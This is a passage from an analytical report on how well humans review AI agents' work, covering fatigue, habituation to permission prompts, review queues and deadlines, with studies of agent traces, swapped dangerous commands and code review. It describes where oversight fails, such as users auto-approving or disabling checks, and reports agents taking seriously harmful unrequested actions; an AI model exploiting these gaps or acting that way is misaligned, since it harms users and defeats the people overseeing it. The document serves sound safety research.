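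Looser supervision is a more serious alternative explanation. The last two promotions also let examiners sign off more of their work without a senior colleague's approval. With experience taken into account, the grant rate rose by 5.0 points between GS-7 and GS-13, while hours fell by 39%. It rose by another 5.8 points over the last two promotions, while hours fell by only 15%. Reduced supervision may explain some of that second rise, but so could shorter time, because on a curve like Bartolucci and Vivo's, losing an hour does more damage when fewer hours are left.

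The study cannot provide a value for *h* because nobody knows which applications deserved rejection. More grants could mean fewer unjustified rejections, although the renewal and citation records are evidence against this. Naito cites the study to support a broader claim that detection falls once the volume of work multiplied by the review time per item exceeds the reviewers' capacity, but he calls that constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis.

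More time also helps only if reviewers spend it on the part of the item that contains the error. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people looking for errors in the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. The agent produces a trace, a record of its steps and its reasons for them. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

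In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed answers were wrong. The most common fault, which affected six participants, was that the agent failed to find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three of the six noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct answer.

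The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants recognised 39% of wrong answers and spent an average of 427 seconds on each. With a text that cited its evidence, they recognised 52% and spent 294 seconds, and with a checklist of requirements and assumptions, they recognised 65% and spent 542 seconds. Participants therefore took longer with the flowchart than with the cited text and caught fewer errors. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so some of these differences may reflect task difficulty. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

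The third study compared the existing trace display with a new one built around the checklist. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per item, and half of the outputs were wrong, so rarity cannot explain the misses. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong outputs (54%) with each display, at just under four minutes per item. They spent an average of 252 seconds on errors they missed and 271 on those they caught with the old display, compared with 234 and 230 seconds with the new one. The main change was in participants' confidence when they approved a wrong output, which averaged 3.6 on a seven-point scale with the old display and 4.8 with the new one.

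Participants often checked what was easy to verify, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Their review times cannot be used to estimate the residual-error curve, because participants decided how long to look and may have spent longer on difficult items, which would hide any benefit of extra time. The patent study is more informative on this point because the office set the hours.

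### Fatigue, hurry and habit

A radiologist made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the typical 50. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as an example of fatigue. But the radiologist may also have been rushing to finish, or grown used to seeing normal images. People often call all of these "reviewer fatigue", although they have different causes and probably need different remedies.

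| Effect | Cause | What should restore detection |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decline | A long time on the task without a break | Rest |
| Hurrying | Work waiting in the queue | A shorter queue |
| Habituation | A long run of harmless items | Fewer harmless items |

### Decline over a watch

Psychologists call the decline in a person's performance over the course of a monitoring task the *vigilance decrement*. Zhang and colleagues take their real-world figures from a study of mammogram reading by Cowley and Gale (1997). The rate at which radiologists correctly recalled women for further tests fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings.

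In the example pipeline, 100 items are a full day's work for one reviewer. If *h* fell by the same 12 points over the day, from 0.76 to 0.64, the average would still be 0.70 and the team would still miss 6 errors a day, but reviewers would be one and a half times as likely to miss an error at the end of the day as at the start. Each reviewer sees only about one error a day, so nobody would notice this pattern from ordinary work.

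The figures come from one old study of film reading. Its title refers to time-of-day effects, which could be confounded with the effect of the number of readings. Zhang and colleagues do not report the corresponding rate of false recalls, so it is unclear whether the radiologists became less skilled or less willing to recall. Both may happen, since vigilance experiments cited in the paper (Gyles, McCarley and Yamani, 2023) found changes in bias, which corresponds to the cut-off, and in lapses of attention.

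How performance declines over time probably depends on the task. According to Zhang and colleagues, performance on simple, repetitive tasks often falls quickly at first and then levels off, while performance on complex tasks that need sustained thought tends to hold steady for a while before dropping. If so, an hour-long test of code reviewers could miss a decline that starts later.

### Hurrying under a backlog

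A backlog can lower the detection rate of a fully alert reviewer. Bartolucci and Vivo explain how this can even be a sensible response. In their model, the reviewer glances at a draft and estimates the chance *π* that it contains an error. Each minute of review has a cost *θ*, because it delays everything else in the queue, and an escaped error causes a loss *K*. After *t* minutes the expected loss from a remaining error is *Kπ*e^(−*κt*), so another moment of review is worthwhile as long as

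*κKπ* · e^(−*κt*) > *θ*

The reviewer should therefore pass any draft with *π* below *θ*/(*κK*) without checking it, and spend ln(*κKπ*/*θ*)/*κ* minutes on each of the others. A longer queue raises *θ*, so more drafts go through unchecked and the rest get less time. With the example pipeline's value of *κ*, each doubling of *θ* shortens every review by one minute. If a reviewer spends 3 minutes per item in a quiet week, successive doublings would cut that to 2 minutes, then 1, then none, and *h* would fall from 0.70 to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.

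The cost of delay depends on the queue, and the queue depends on how long reviews take, so Bartolucci and Vivo solve for the level at which the two are consistent. In one numerical illustration, making risky drafts more common raised the threshold for checking a draft from an 11% chance of error to 33%, because the extra checking left everyone with less time. This is worrying for work such as quarter-end reporting, where busy periods also bring harder items, because reviewers would check least when errors were most likely.

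This theory describes how a rational reviewer would behave and includes no measurements of real reviewers. The patent study is the closest evidence, but it concerns a permanent cut in hours, not a temporary queue.

Hurrying can still be better than leaving items unread. Suppose only 15 of the example pipeline's 20 reviewers come to work. If they keep to 3 minutes per item, they check three quarters of the items and catch 10.5 errors. If they check everything at 2.25 minutes per item, *h* falls to 0.63 and they catch 12.6. The advantage comes from the steep start of the curve, so it would shrink or reverse for items that reviewers need the first minute or two to understand.

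### Habituation to approval prompts

Habituation means that people respond less and less to a signal that keeps turning out to be harmless. Someone who sees dozens of permission prompts for routine commands learns that "approve" is almost always the right answer. Habituation is closely related to the low-prevalence effect and could partly be the early stage of that effect, since a user may need a few dozen prompts to learn how rare dangerous commands are.

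The best evidence on approval prompts is Anthropic's experiment with swapped commands, published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. The swap changed only the prompt's text, so approving it did no harm.

Overall, testers rejected 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. They rejected about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked the same commands at a rate that did not change with session length, and it let through only six of the commands that testers caught.

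Most of the misses had little to do with repetition during the session, since testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. A limit on prompts per session would have raised the detection rate to only about 17%. Testers may have got into the habit of approving commands in earlier work with coding agents, failed to recognise the danger, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage.

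The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation, but tiredness or a wish to finish a paid task would have the same effect. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised the position of the command. If it did not, testers who saw the command late may have differed from the others, for example by working faster and approving more prompts. Anthropic also does not give the number of testers in the late group, so the precision of the 5% figure is unknown.

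There is no false rejection rate for the testers either. A shift of about 0.7 standard deviations in their cut-off for rejecting commands would explain the whole drop without any loss of skill. In that case, they would also have rejected fewer harmless commands as the session went on. If their false rejection rate stayed the same, they had become worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones.

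The artificial setting could have biased the catch rate in either direction. The lack of real stakes probably made testers less careful, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Because Anthropic was testing its own product, an independent replication would be valuable.

In ordinary use, users approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 39% of plans. This comparison avoids the problem of artificial stakes, but it is harder to interpret because plans and prompts differ in more than how often they appear. A plan covers a whole task in language the user can judge, and a user may reject an error-free plan because they would like a different approach. Most commands are probably harmless and deserve approval.

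Repeated prompts may also lead people to remove the review step. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically allows some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command outright, while another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Where such a setting applies, nobody reviews the command, so the detection rate is zero.

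Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between users or tasks could explain part of the gap.

### When more escalation lets more danger through

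If every review makes the next one less reliable, sending reviewers harmless items makes them more likely to misjudge later ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect for an AI agent. The simulation used 125 actions, most of them deliberately difficult, of which Turan labelled 42 safe and 83 dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Fixed rules scored the risk of clear cases, and a language model scored the ambiguous ones. Actions that scored above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran without review.

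The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first *C* reviews. After that, the detection rate falls by 2 percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. Turan varied the threshold and recorded the share of dangerous actions that got through.

| Reviews before fatigue begins, *C* | Safest share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
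|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, escalating about two thirds of the actions was safer than escalating all of them. With *C* = 25, the share of dangerous actions the reviewer catches falls to its floor of 20% after 65 reviews. If all 125 actions are escalated, the reviewer checks the last 60 at that rate. When Turan assumed a reviewer who never makes mistakes, the cheapest policy was to escalate almost everything.

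Turan states that the result follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve and is not an empirical finding about people. The result also depends on the risk scores being informative, because fatigue is a reason to review less only when the system can pick out items that are safer than average. If the scores were random, full escalation would let the least danger through, since the detection rate never falls below 20% and every additional review would still catch some.

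How much safer they need to be depends on how steep the decline is. Suppose someone adds an item with error chance *q* at the start of a session. The reviewer catches an error in it with probability *h*(start), but every later item moves one place further along the decline. If the later items have an average error chance *p*, the total loss is *p* · [*h*(start) − *h*(end)]. On fatigue grounds alone, the extra item is worth leaving out only if

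*q* / *p* < [*h*(start) − *h*(end)] / *h*(start)

The right side is the proportion of the detection rate that the reviewer loses over the session. It is 80% for Turan's reviewer once detection reaches the floor, but only about 15% for the mammogram readers. In the example pipeline, where 1% of items contain errors, a decline like the mammogram readers' would justify leaving out only items with less than a 0.15% chance of error. Anthropic's testers lost about 70% of their initial detection rate. If repetition caused all of that loss, the limit would be 0.7%, and the case for filtering out routine prompts would be much stronger.

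Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to Zhang and colleagues. Their system, FALCON, uses *learning to defer*, in which a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. Most earlier methods assumed that the person's accuracy never changes. FALCON decides who should handle each case based on the case itself and how many cases the person has already handled. An operator can also set limits on the share of cases that go to the person.

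In FALCON's model of human performance, accuracy rises during a short warm-up, peaks and then falls along an S-shaped curve to a floor. Only cases that the person handles cause fatigue, and the person does not recover until the next session. Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images, in sessions of 100 or 200 images, and it outperformed four existing methods. Their main measure averages accuracy over different ways of dividing the work between the machine and the person. On one set, with fatigue patterns that FALCON had not specifically trained on, it scored 71.7 against 67.5 for the best alternative when the person tired rapidly, and 79.7 against 77.3 when the person stayed fresh.

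The people in these tests were simulated, and their accuracy followed the same type of curve used to train FALCON. The test based on the mammogram study applied that study's decline to simulated readings of tissue images. The results show that a system can make good use of a known fatigue curve, but not that real reviewers follow one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats every case as equally tiring. This could be a significant flaw, because a system that learns to defer tends to send people the hard cases, which probably tire them faster.

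## How many items reviewers can handle and how long items wait

Reviewers hurry when work piles up, so the detection rate depends partly on whether a team has enough reviewing time. Naito states the minimum requirement as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of items that arrive for review in a period, *L* is the reviewer time that one item needs at the intended depth, and *C* is the reviewer time available in that period. Utilisation, *ρ*, is the left side divided by the right.

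The example pipeline needs 100 hours of review a day, exactly what 20 reviewers supply, so *ρ* = 1. Twenty-five reviewers supply 125 hours, so *ρ* = 0.8. If volume rose from 2,000 items to 3,000, a team of 20 would have to leave a third of the items unread or cut each review to 2 minutes.

### Why a fully used team falls behind

Twenty reviewers just meet the condition, but their queue still grows. A backlog carries over from one day to the next according to a rule that Naito also uses:

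backlog tomorrow = max(0, backlog today + work arriving − capacity)

Items left over from a busy day wait until the next morning. On a quiet day, the reviewers may empty the queue and have time to spare, but they cannot save that time for a later busy day. The backlog in the formula therefore never falls below zero, and quiet days do not fully make up for busy ones.

Suppose items arrive independently, at an average of 2,000 a day. The daily number then typically differs from the average by about 45. If every review takes exactly 3 minutes, a team of 20 can check 2,000 items a day, but its expected backlog still keeps growing, reaching about 540 items after 250 working days and 1,100 after 1,000. A team of 25 can check 500 more items a day than arrive on average, so it hardly ever carries work over to the next day.

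### Little's law and the single-reviewer queue

The length of a queue and the time items spend in it are linked by Little's law:

average number of items at the review step = arrival rate × average latency

The law holds for any pattern of arrivals and review times, provided the queue doesn't keep growing. A manager can use it to estimate latency without timing individual items. If 400 items arrive per hour and an average of 200 are waiting or under review, the average latency is half an hour.

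Little's law also gives the latency of a single reviewer with a personal queue. Suppose items arrive at random and review times average 3 minutes but vary widely, following an exponential distribution, in which short reviews are common and long ones are rare. With this distribution, the review in progress always has another 3 minutes to run on average, however long it has already taken. A new item that finds *n* items at the step therefore expects a latency of 3 × (*n* + 1) minutes. By Little's law, *n* averages the arrival rate times the latency *T*, so

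*T* = 3 + *ρT*, which gives *T* = 3 / (1 − *ρ*).

| Utilisation | Items per day | Mean latency | Average number at the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 6 minutes | 1 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 15 minutes | 4 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 30 minutes | 9 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 60 minutes | 19 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 300 minutes | 99 |

Going from 90 to 95 items a day adds less than 6% to the reviewer's output but doubles the latency of every item. An organisation that keeps its reviewers busy 95% of the time to save money will therefore have slow reviews, even though it has enough reviewers to meet the capacity condition.

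### Variable review times

For a single reviewer and any distribution of review times, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the mean wait before a review starts:

*W* = [*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)] × [(1 + *c*²) / 2] × *S*

The wait is the product of a congestion factor, a variability factor and the mean review time *S*. The *squared coefficient of variation*, *c*², is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. It is 0 when every review takes the same time and 1 when review times are exponentially distributed. Latency is the wait plus the review time.

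Now suppose that 90% of reviews take 1 minute and 10% take 21 minutes. The mean is still 3 minutes, but *c*² is 4.

| Review times, all averaging 3 minutes | *c*² | Latency at *ρ* = 0.8 | Latency at *ρ* = 0.9 | Latency at *ρ* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 minutes | 0 | 9 minutes | 16.5 minutes | 31.5 minutes |
| Exponential | 1 | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Mostly 1 minute, sometimes 21 | 4 | 33 minutes | 70.5 minutes | 145.5 minutes |

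Long reviews delay other items out of proportion to their number. The 21-minute reviews make up a tenth of the items but 70% of the reviewer's working time, so an item that arrives while the reviewer is busy will usually have to wait for one of them to finish. Many teams report average review time, which does not show this effect.

Uneven arrivals lengthen waits, as uneven review times do. Bartolucci and Vivo use an approximation by Kingman that replaces the 1 in the variability factor with the squared coefficient of variation of the times between arrivals. This value is 1 for random arrivals and higher for bursts, such as when an agent submits 30 code changes at once. With exponentially distributed review times and *ρ* = 0.8, raising the value from 1 to 4 increases the wait from 12 minutes to about 30. The approximation is most accurate when reviewers are busy almost all the time.

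### Several reviewers sharing a queue

The latencies so far apply when each item belongs to a particular reviewer. Waits are much shorter if items go to whoever is free next. *SARC* (2026), a framework for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run, uses the standard formula for this case:

*W* = *P* / (*kμ* − *λ*)

Here *k* is the number of reviewers, *μ* is the number of items one reviewer can check per minute, *λ* is the number arriving per minute, and *P* is the probability that a new item finds every reviewer busy. *P* comes from a longer expression called the Erlang C formula.

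If the example pipeline has 25 reviewers sharing one queue, all of them are busy when 21% of new items arrive, and the mean wait is under 8 seconds. With 25 separate queues, the mean wait would be 12 minutes at the same utilisation. Even with 21 reviewers sharing a queue, each busy 95% of the time, the mean wait would be only about 2.3 minutes. Large teams with a shared queue can therefore run at a utilisation that would be unworkable for one person.

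*SARC* concludes that whoever sets the rule for escalating items also decides how many reviewers the system needs. If a stricter rule raised escalations by 20% and the team stayed at 25 reviewers, *ρ* would rise from 0.8 to 0.96. The mean wait would grow nearly 19-fold, to about 2 minutes 20 seconds. That is still short, but another 5% rise in escalations would push the team past its capacity, and the queue would grow without limit.

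### When escaped errors come back

The capacity condition counts each item once, but some items come back. Bartolucci and Vivo model a team that either does its tasks by hand or reviews drafts written by AI. In their main numerical example, the team has one hour of attention available per hour, and a manual task takes one hour on average, with little variation (*c*² = 0.10). Producing an AI draft takes no human time, and reviewing it takes half an hour. In 15% of cases, an error escapes the review and returns to the same team as rework.

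The mean human time per AI-assisted task is 0.85 hours, which implies that the average rework takes about 2 hours 20 minutes. AI therefore saves 15% of the team's time. But most tasks now take half an hour and a few take several hours, so *c*² rises to 1.25. By the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, AI shortens the wait only if

(1 + *c*²(AI)) / (1 + *c*²(manual)) < (*τ*(manual) / *τ*(AI))² × (1 − *λτ*(AI)) / (1 − *λτ*(manual))

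where *τ* is the mean human time per task and *λ* is the number of tasks arriving per hour. The left side measures how much less predictable the work has become, and here it is about 2.05. The right side measures how much unpredictability the time saving can offset. It grows as the manual team approaches full use, because even a small saving then relieves a lot of congestion. The two sides are equal at about 0.76 tasks per hour. Below that rate, AI assistance makes the average wait longer.

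| Tasks per hour | Wait, manual | Wait, AI-assisted | Wait plus work, manual | Wait plus work, AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14 minutes | 20 minutes | 74 minutes | 71 minutes |
| 0.6 | 50 minutes | 60 minutes | 110 minutes | 111 minutes |
| 0.76 | 105 minutes | 105 minutes | 165 minutes | 156 minutes |
| 0.9 | 297 minutes | 187 minutes | 357 minutes | 238 minutes |

The last two columns weaken the result considerably. Bartolucci and Vivo compare how long tasks wait before work begins, but most people care about when a task is finished. Measured by time to completion, AI assistance is slower only between about 0.48 and 0.67 tasks per hour, and never by much more than a minute. The slowdown becomes serious when rework is rarer but takes longer. If 5% of drafts came back and each needed 7 hours of rework, the mean work time per task would still be 0.85 hours, but at 0.6 tasks per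 hour the time to completion would be 163 minutes, compared with 110 for manual work.

The formula also treats a review and its later rework as one unbroken job. If rework came back as a separate job at a random later time, and both waits were counted, the waits would cross at about 0.69 tasks per hour instead of 0.76, so the exact threshold matters less than the mechanism behind it.

Bartolucci and Vivo also show that if tasks are all alike and the team can keep up with or without AI, the wait is always shortest when AI is used for all of the tasks or none of them. Partial use matters when the team can't keep up by hand. At 1.1 tasks per hour, this team would need to send more than 61% of tasks through AI to avoid falling steadily behind. AI can help an overloaded team keep up only if review plus expected rework takes less time than doing the task manually. In this example, that stops being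 true once more than about 21% of drafts come back. An organisation can easily misjudge this if customers or another department bear the rework, because the reviewing team's records will show only the time saved.

Returning items also add to reviewers' work in the example pipeline. Suppose each of the 6 errors that escape review each day later takes a reviewer 2 hours to fix, and each of the 113 rejected items comes back once for a second check. This adds almost 18 hours to the 100 hours of first reviews and raises the utilisation of 25 reviewers from 0.8 to 0.94. If review times are exponential, the six long jobs also raise *c*² from 1 to about 4.3. Better detection would therefore shorten the queue as well as reduce harm, and fewer false rejections would also shorten the queue.

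### How congestion changes what reviewers check

In Bartolucci and Vivo's account of hurrying, the threshold below which a reviewer skips a draft rises in proportion to the value of a minute of reviewer time. That time is valuable because, under the queue formula, a slightly longer average review delays every task behind it. The added delay is proportional to 1 / (1 − *ρ*)² if arrivals, capacity and the variability term stay fixed.

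Raising *ρ* from 0.8 to 0.9 therefore makes a minute of review four times as costly. A reviewer who used to skip drafts with less than a 2% chance of error would now skip those below 8%. The actual change would be smaller, because skipping drafts frees time and shortens the queue, although some skipped errors return as rework. In Bartolucci and Vivo's illustration with riskier drafts, utilisation rises only from 0.50 to 0.62, while the mean wait rises from 45 to 106 minutes. The model can also have more than one solution, because the threshold and the queue depend on each other. The same workload might therefore support either a careful team with a short queue or a hurried one with a long queue.

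Reviewers can keep the queue stable by checking less, so a stable queue is weak evidence that the team has enough time. A manager who monitors the queue would also need to track how much time reviewers spend on each item and how many items they approve without looking.

### When volume keeps growing

Naito considers what happens over several years if the work grows by a constant percentage and reviewing capacity grows by a constant amount. Let the work grow at a yearly rate *g*, and let *s* be the ratio of capacity to work at the start. If capacity grows by a fraction *a* of its starting level each year, the team runs out of time in year *t*, where

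(1 + *g*)^*t* = *s* · (1 + *at*)

Compound growth always overtakes linear growth, so this equation has a solution for any positive *g*. If capacity does not grow, *t* = ln(*s*) / ln(1 + *g*).

With 25 reviewers, the example pipeline starts at *s* = 1.25. If volume grows by 30% a year and nobody joins the team, the reviewers reach full capacity after about 10 months. Hiring 5 more reviewers every year extends this to about 2.3 years. Doubling a fixed capacity delays the limit by ln(2) / ln(1.3), or 2.6 years, whatever the size of the team. Even a permanent 95% cut in the work delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing growth has a larger effect over time, since halving the rate from 30% to 15% nearly doubles whatever time remains.

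Naito therefore favours limits on how much each person can submit. He also suggests a fixed cap on total review time, with unfinished items carried over to the next period. The cap keeps reviewers from having to rush, but waits keep growing if more work arrives than it allows. If submissions grow at a compound rate, the backlog stays bounded only if a shrinking share of them is admitted.

The obvious objection is that better tools could make reviewers faster every year, so that capacity also grows at a compound rate. Naito's third corollary covers this case. If capacity grows at a yearly rate *h*, the work overtakes it only if *g* is greater than *h*, after

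*t* = ln(*s*) / [ln(1 + *g*) − ln(1 + *h*)]

With *g* at 30% and *h* at 20%, the example team could keep up for 2.8 years instead of 10 months. If *h* matched *g*, it could keep up indefinitely. Naito doubts that this can happen, because the reviewing workforce would have to grow as fast as AI-assisted output, and he expects tools to speed up reviewers only by a limited factor. His whole conclusion depends on that limit, which is an assumption. The AI models that write more items may also get better at helping people check them. If so, the benefit of each tool depends on whether it saves time at the same detection rate or by encouraging people to look less closely.

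The growth in volume is also uncertain. Naito cites the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting, but one month is too little data to establish a yearly rate. His simulations assume that submissions grow by 10% to 27% a year.

His argument is strongest for institutions such as patent offices, which cannot easily control how many submissions they receive. A company that runs its own agents can slow them down, although it may not want to.

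### Evidence from code review

Software companies have provided the best test so far of what happens when there is more output than reviewers can handle. Developers usually submit a code change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can comment on and approve before someone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025. Engineers were to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

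The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but 1.5 times as many reviewers, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The median size of a change had also grown from 35 lines to 61, which probably made each one slower to review.

By the capacity condition, a team in this position has to spend more time on review, review faster or leave some work unreviewed. The table shows how the shares of pull requests changed. The last two columns, which are approximate, combine these shares with the growth in pull requests and reviewers.

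| Human review received | Share before | Share by April 2026 | Growth in number | Growth per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 89% | 68% | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| With a written comment | 39% | 21% | 1.7 times | 1.1 times |
| Approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% | about 3 times | about 2 times |

Each person commented on about as many pull requests as before, and nearly all the extra reviews were approvals without comments. The median reviewer also commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. It was therefore as if each person had a nearly fixed capacity for reviewing with comments. Over the same period, the share of pull requests reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

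The figures show that reviewers wrote less per change, but not how many more errors they missed. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, and He and colleagues did not measure how long people spent on each review.

The effect on latency is easy to miss in the company's overall figures. He and his colleagues measured the time from the first version of a change until someone merged or closed it, and tracked the time within which 90% of merged changes were finished (the 90th percentile). For all merged changes, this peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For those that received a commented review, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, up from 63 before the growth began. The overall figure improved because more changes bypassed this kind of review, some of them through a new system of AI review and automatic approval.

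Bartolucci and Vivo's theory of congestion predicts this pattern, but the pattern does not confirm that individual reviewers were weighing risk against delay. The company deliberately changed its process, and reviewers may have commented less because an AI reviewer had already done so. After allowing for size, AI-written changes were about as likely to receive a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, so reviewers don't seem to have singled them out for more or less checking.

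The evidence on rework is mixed. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, which could mean more errors were coming back. However, He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired new AI-written code or older faults. AI-written changes did not go through more rounds of review, and developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes. After merging an AI-written change, authors were more likely to submit a bug fix within a week, but they also submitted more new features, by almost as much. These measures would miss faults that take months to appear, so the study is weaker evidence against a slow decline in quality than against a sudden collapse.

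The company is only one case, and it favours AI because it had unlimited tool budgets and a public target that rewarded merged changes. Its pull requests tripled in little more than a year, far faster than Naito assumes, while the number of reviewers grew by half. A single increase does not show whether growth will keep compounding.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Pull requests without signs of AI use received a human review about 80% of the time, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for much of the gap. Among "fleet operators", a group with heavily automated output, the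 review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already about 50% in early 2024, so part of the difference predates coding agents.

Comments per thousand lines of code fell by roughly half from early 2024, for both AI-assisted and other pull requests. A shortage of reviewer time affecting both would explain the decline, but so would longer code or discussion moving to other tools.

There is less evidence on whether AI tools are raising reviewers' capacity. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes within a pull request deserved attention. Interviews suggested that growing volume may lead people to adopt AI for review. We cannot infer *h* from how widely developers use AI, because they could be reviewing faster, less thoroughly or both.

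### What the queue models leave out

In practice, reviewers rarely treat all items alike. If urgent items go first, they wait less and the others wait more, so the average wait is a poor estimate for either group. Reviewing the shortest items first lowers the average wait, but a long code change could sit in the queue for days.

The formulas also assume that reviewers are always on duty. If items arrive around the clock but the team works only during the day, an item that arrives in the evening waits until morning however many reviewers there are. The 15-minute latency at *ρ* = 0.8 counts only working time, so the elapsed time could be much longer. Overnight arrivals also reach the team all at once at the start of the shift.

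Specialisation removes much of the benefit of a shared queue. If the example's 25 reviewers split into five groups of 5, each handling one type of item, and the work divides evenly, the mean wait at *ρ* = 0.8 rises from 8 seconds to about 1 minute 40 seconds. If one group receives 30% more than its share, its utilisation is 1.04 and its queue grows without limit, even though the team as a whole has time to spare. Bartolucci and Vivo regard the absence of reviewer layers as one of the most important gaps in their model, because AI may relieve junior staff of routine work while sending more difficult cases to a few senior people, whose overload would not show in an average for the whole team.

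These averages describe a queue that has had time to settle. For a single reviewer at *ρ* = 0.95, the effect of an unusually long or short starting queue fades over roughly 78 hours of reviewing, or about three weeks at 5 hours a day. Volume or staffing will often change before then, so the latency measured in any one week may be far from the formula's prediction.

Bartolucci and Vivo note that users may also respond to delays by giving up, submitting the same request again or finding a way around the review step. Giving up shortens the queue, and repeated requests lengthen it. When work bypasses review, reviewers appear to be keeping up better even though more items go unchecked.

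## When a correct review comes too late

A reviewer who correctly rejects a payment after the bank has sent it may be too late to prevent the loss. The *time available* for a review runs from when an item reaches the review step until nobody can prevent or undo the harm. A bank might be able to recall a transfer for a few hours, and an administrator can restore a deleted file while a backup exists.

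A review stops an error only if the reviewer detects it and the decision arrives within the time available. If these two events are independent, then

effective detection rate = *h* × (chance that the decision arrives in time)

### A 30-minute limit in the example pipeline

Suppose the pipeline releases every item that nobody has rejected within 30 minutes, and nobody can reverse the release. If a single reviewer with exponentially distributed review times takes items in order of arrival, latency also follows an exponential distribution around its mean of 3 / (1 − *ρ*) minutes. The share of items decided after a limit of *D* minutes is then

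e^(−*D*(1 − *ρ*)/3)

| Utilisation | Decided too late | Effective detection rate | Errors stopped in 100 working days | Too late if expired items leave the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.5% | 0.61 | 48 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 37% | 0.44 | 40 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 61% | 0.28 | 26 | 13% |

At *ρ* = 0.9, the mean latency is exactly 30 minutes, but more than a third of decisions come too late. A manager who looked only at the mean would think the reviewer was meeting the limit.

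A reviewer stops the most errors when checking about 78 items a day. One who checks 95 stops only about half as many as one who checks 80. Beyond 78, the delay from a longer queue outweighs the benefit of extra reviews, because the reviewer spends more and more time on items that the pipeline has already released.

The last column shows the effect of a simple remedy, dropping an item from the queue once it has waited 30 minutes. The reviewer then checks slightly fewer items but decides far more of them in time, and at *ρ* = 0.95 the effective detection rate rises from 0.28 to 0.61. The remedy is less attractive if a late rejection could still limit the damage.

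With 25 reviewers sharing a queue at *ρ* = 0.8, almost no item would miss the limit during working hours. But if items arrived evenly around the clock and the team worked an eight-hour day, about 65% of items would miss it, and the effective detection rate would be at most about 0.25.

### When detection and speed are linked

Multiplying *h* by the share of all decisions made in time can give the wrong answer, because the calculation needs the share made in time among the errors that the reviewer detects. Suppose half of the errors are obvious, and the reviewer detects 90% of them and decides 90% of them in time. The other half are subtle, and the reviewer detects 50% of them and decides 30% of them in time. Multiplying the averages gives 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42, but the true effective rate is 0.48, because most of the errors that the reviewer detects are obvious ones, which take less time.

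If a reviewer instead approves quickly but takes a long time to confirm and explain a rejection, reviews that detect errors will take longer than average, and the simple product will be too high.

Hurrying also links the two factors. Suppose the reviewer with 95 items a day cuts the average review from 3 minutes to 2, and *h* falls to 0.60, as on the residual-error curve. Utilisation drops to 0.63 and fewer than 1% of decisions come too late, so the effective rate rises from 0.28 to about 0.60. Under a firm deadline, a quicker and less careful review can stop more errors. A designer still needs to measure both factors under the same conditions, because combining *h* from an unhurried test with the timeliness of hurried reviewers would give 0.70, which this reviewer never achieves.

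### Reviewing before or after the action

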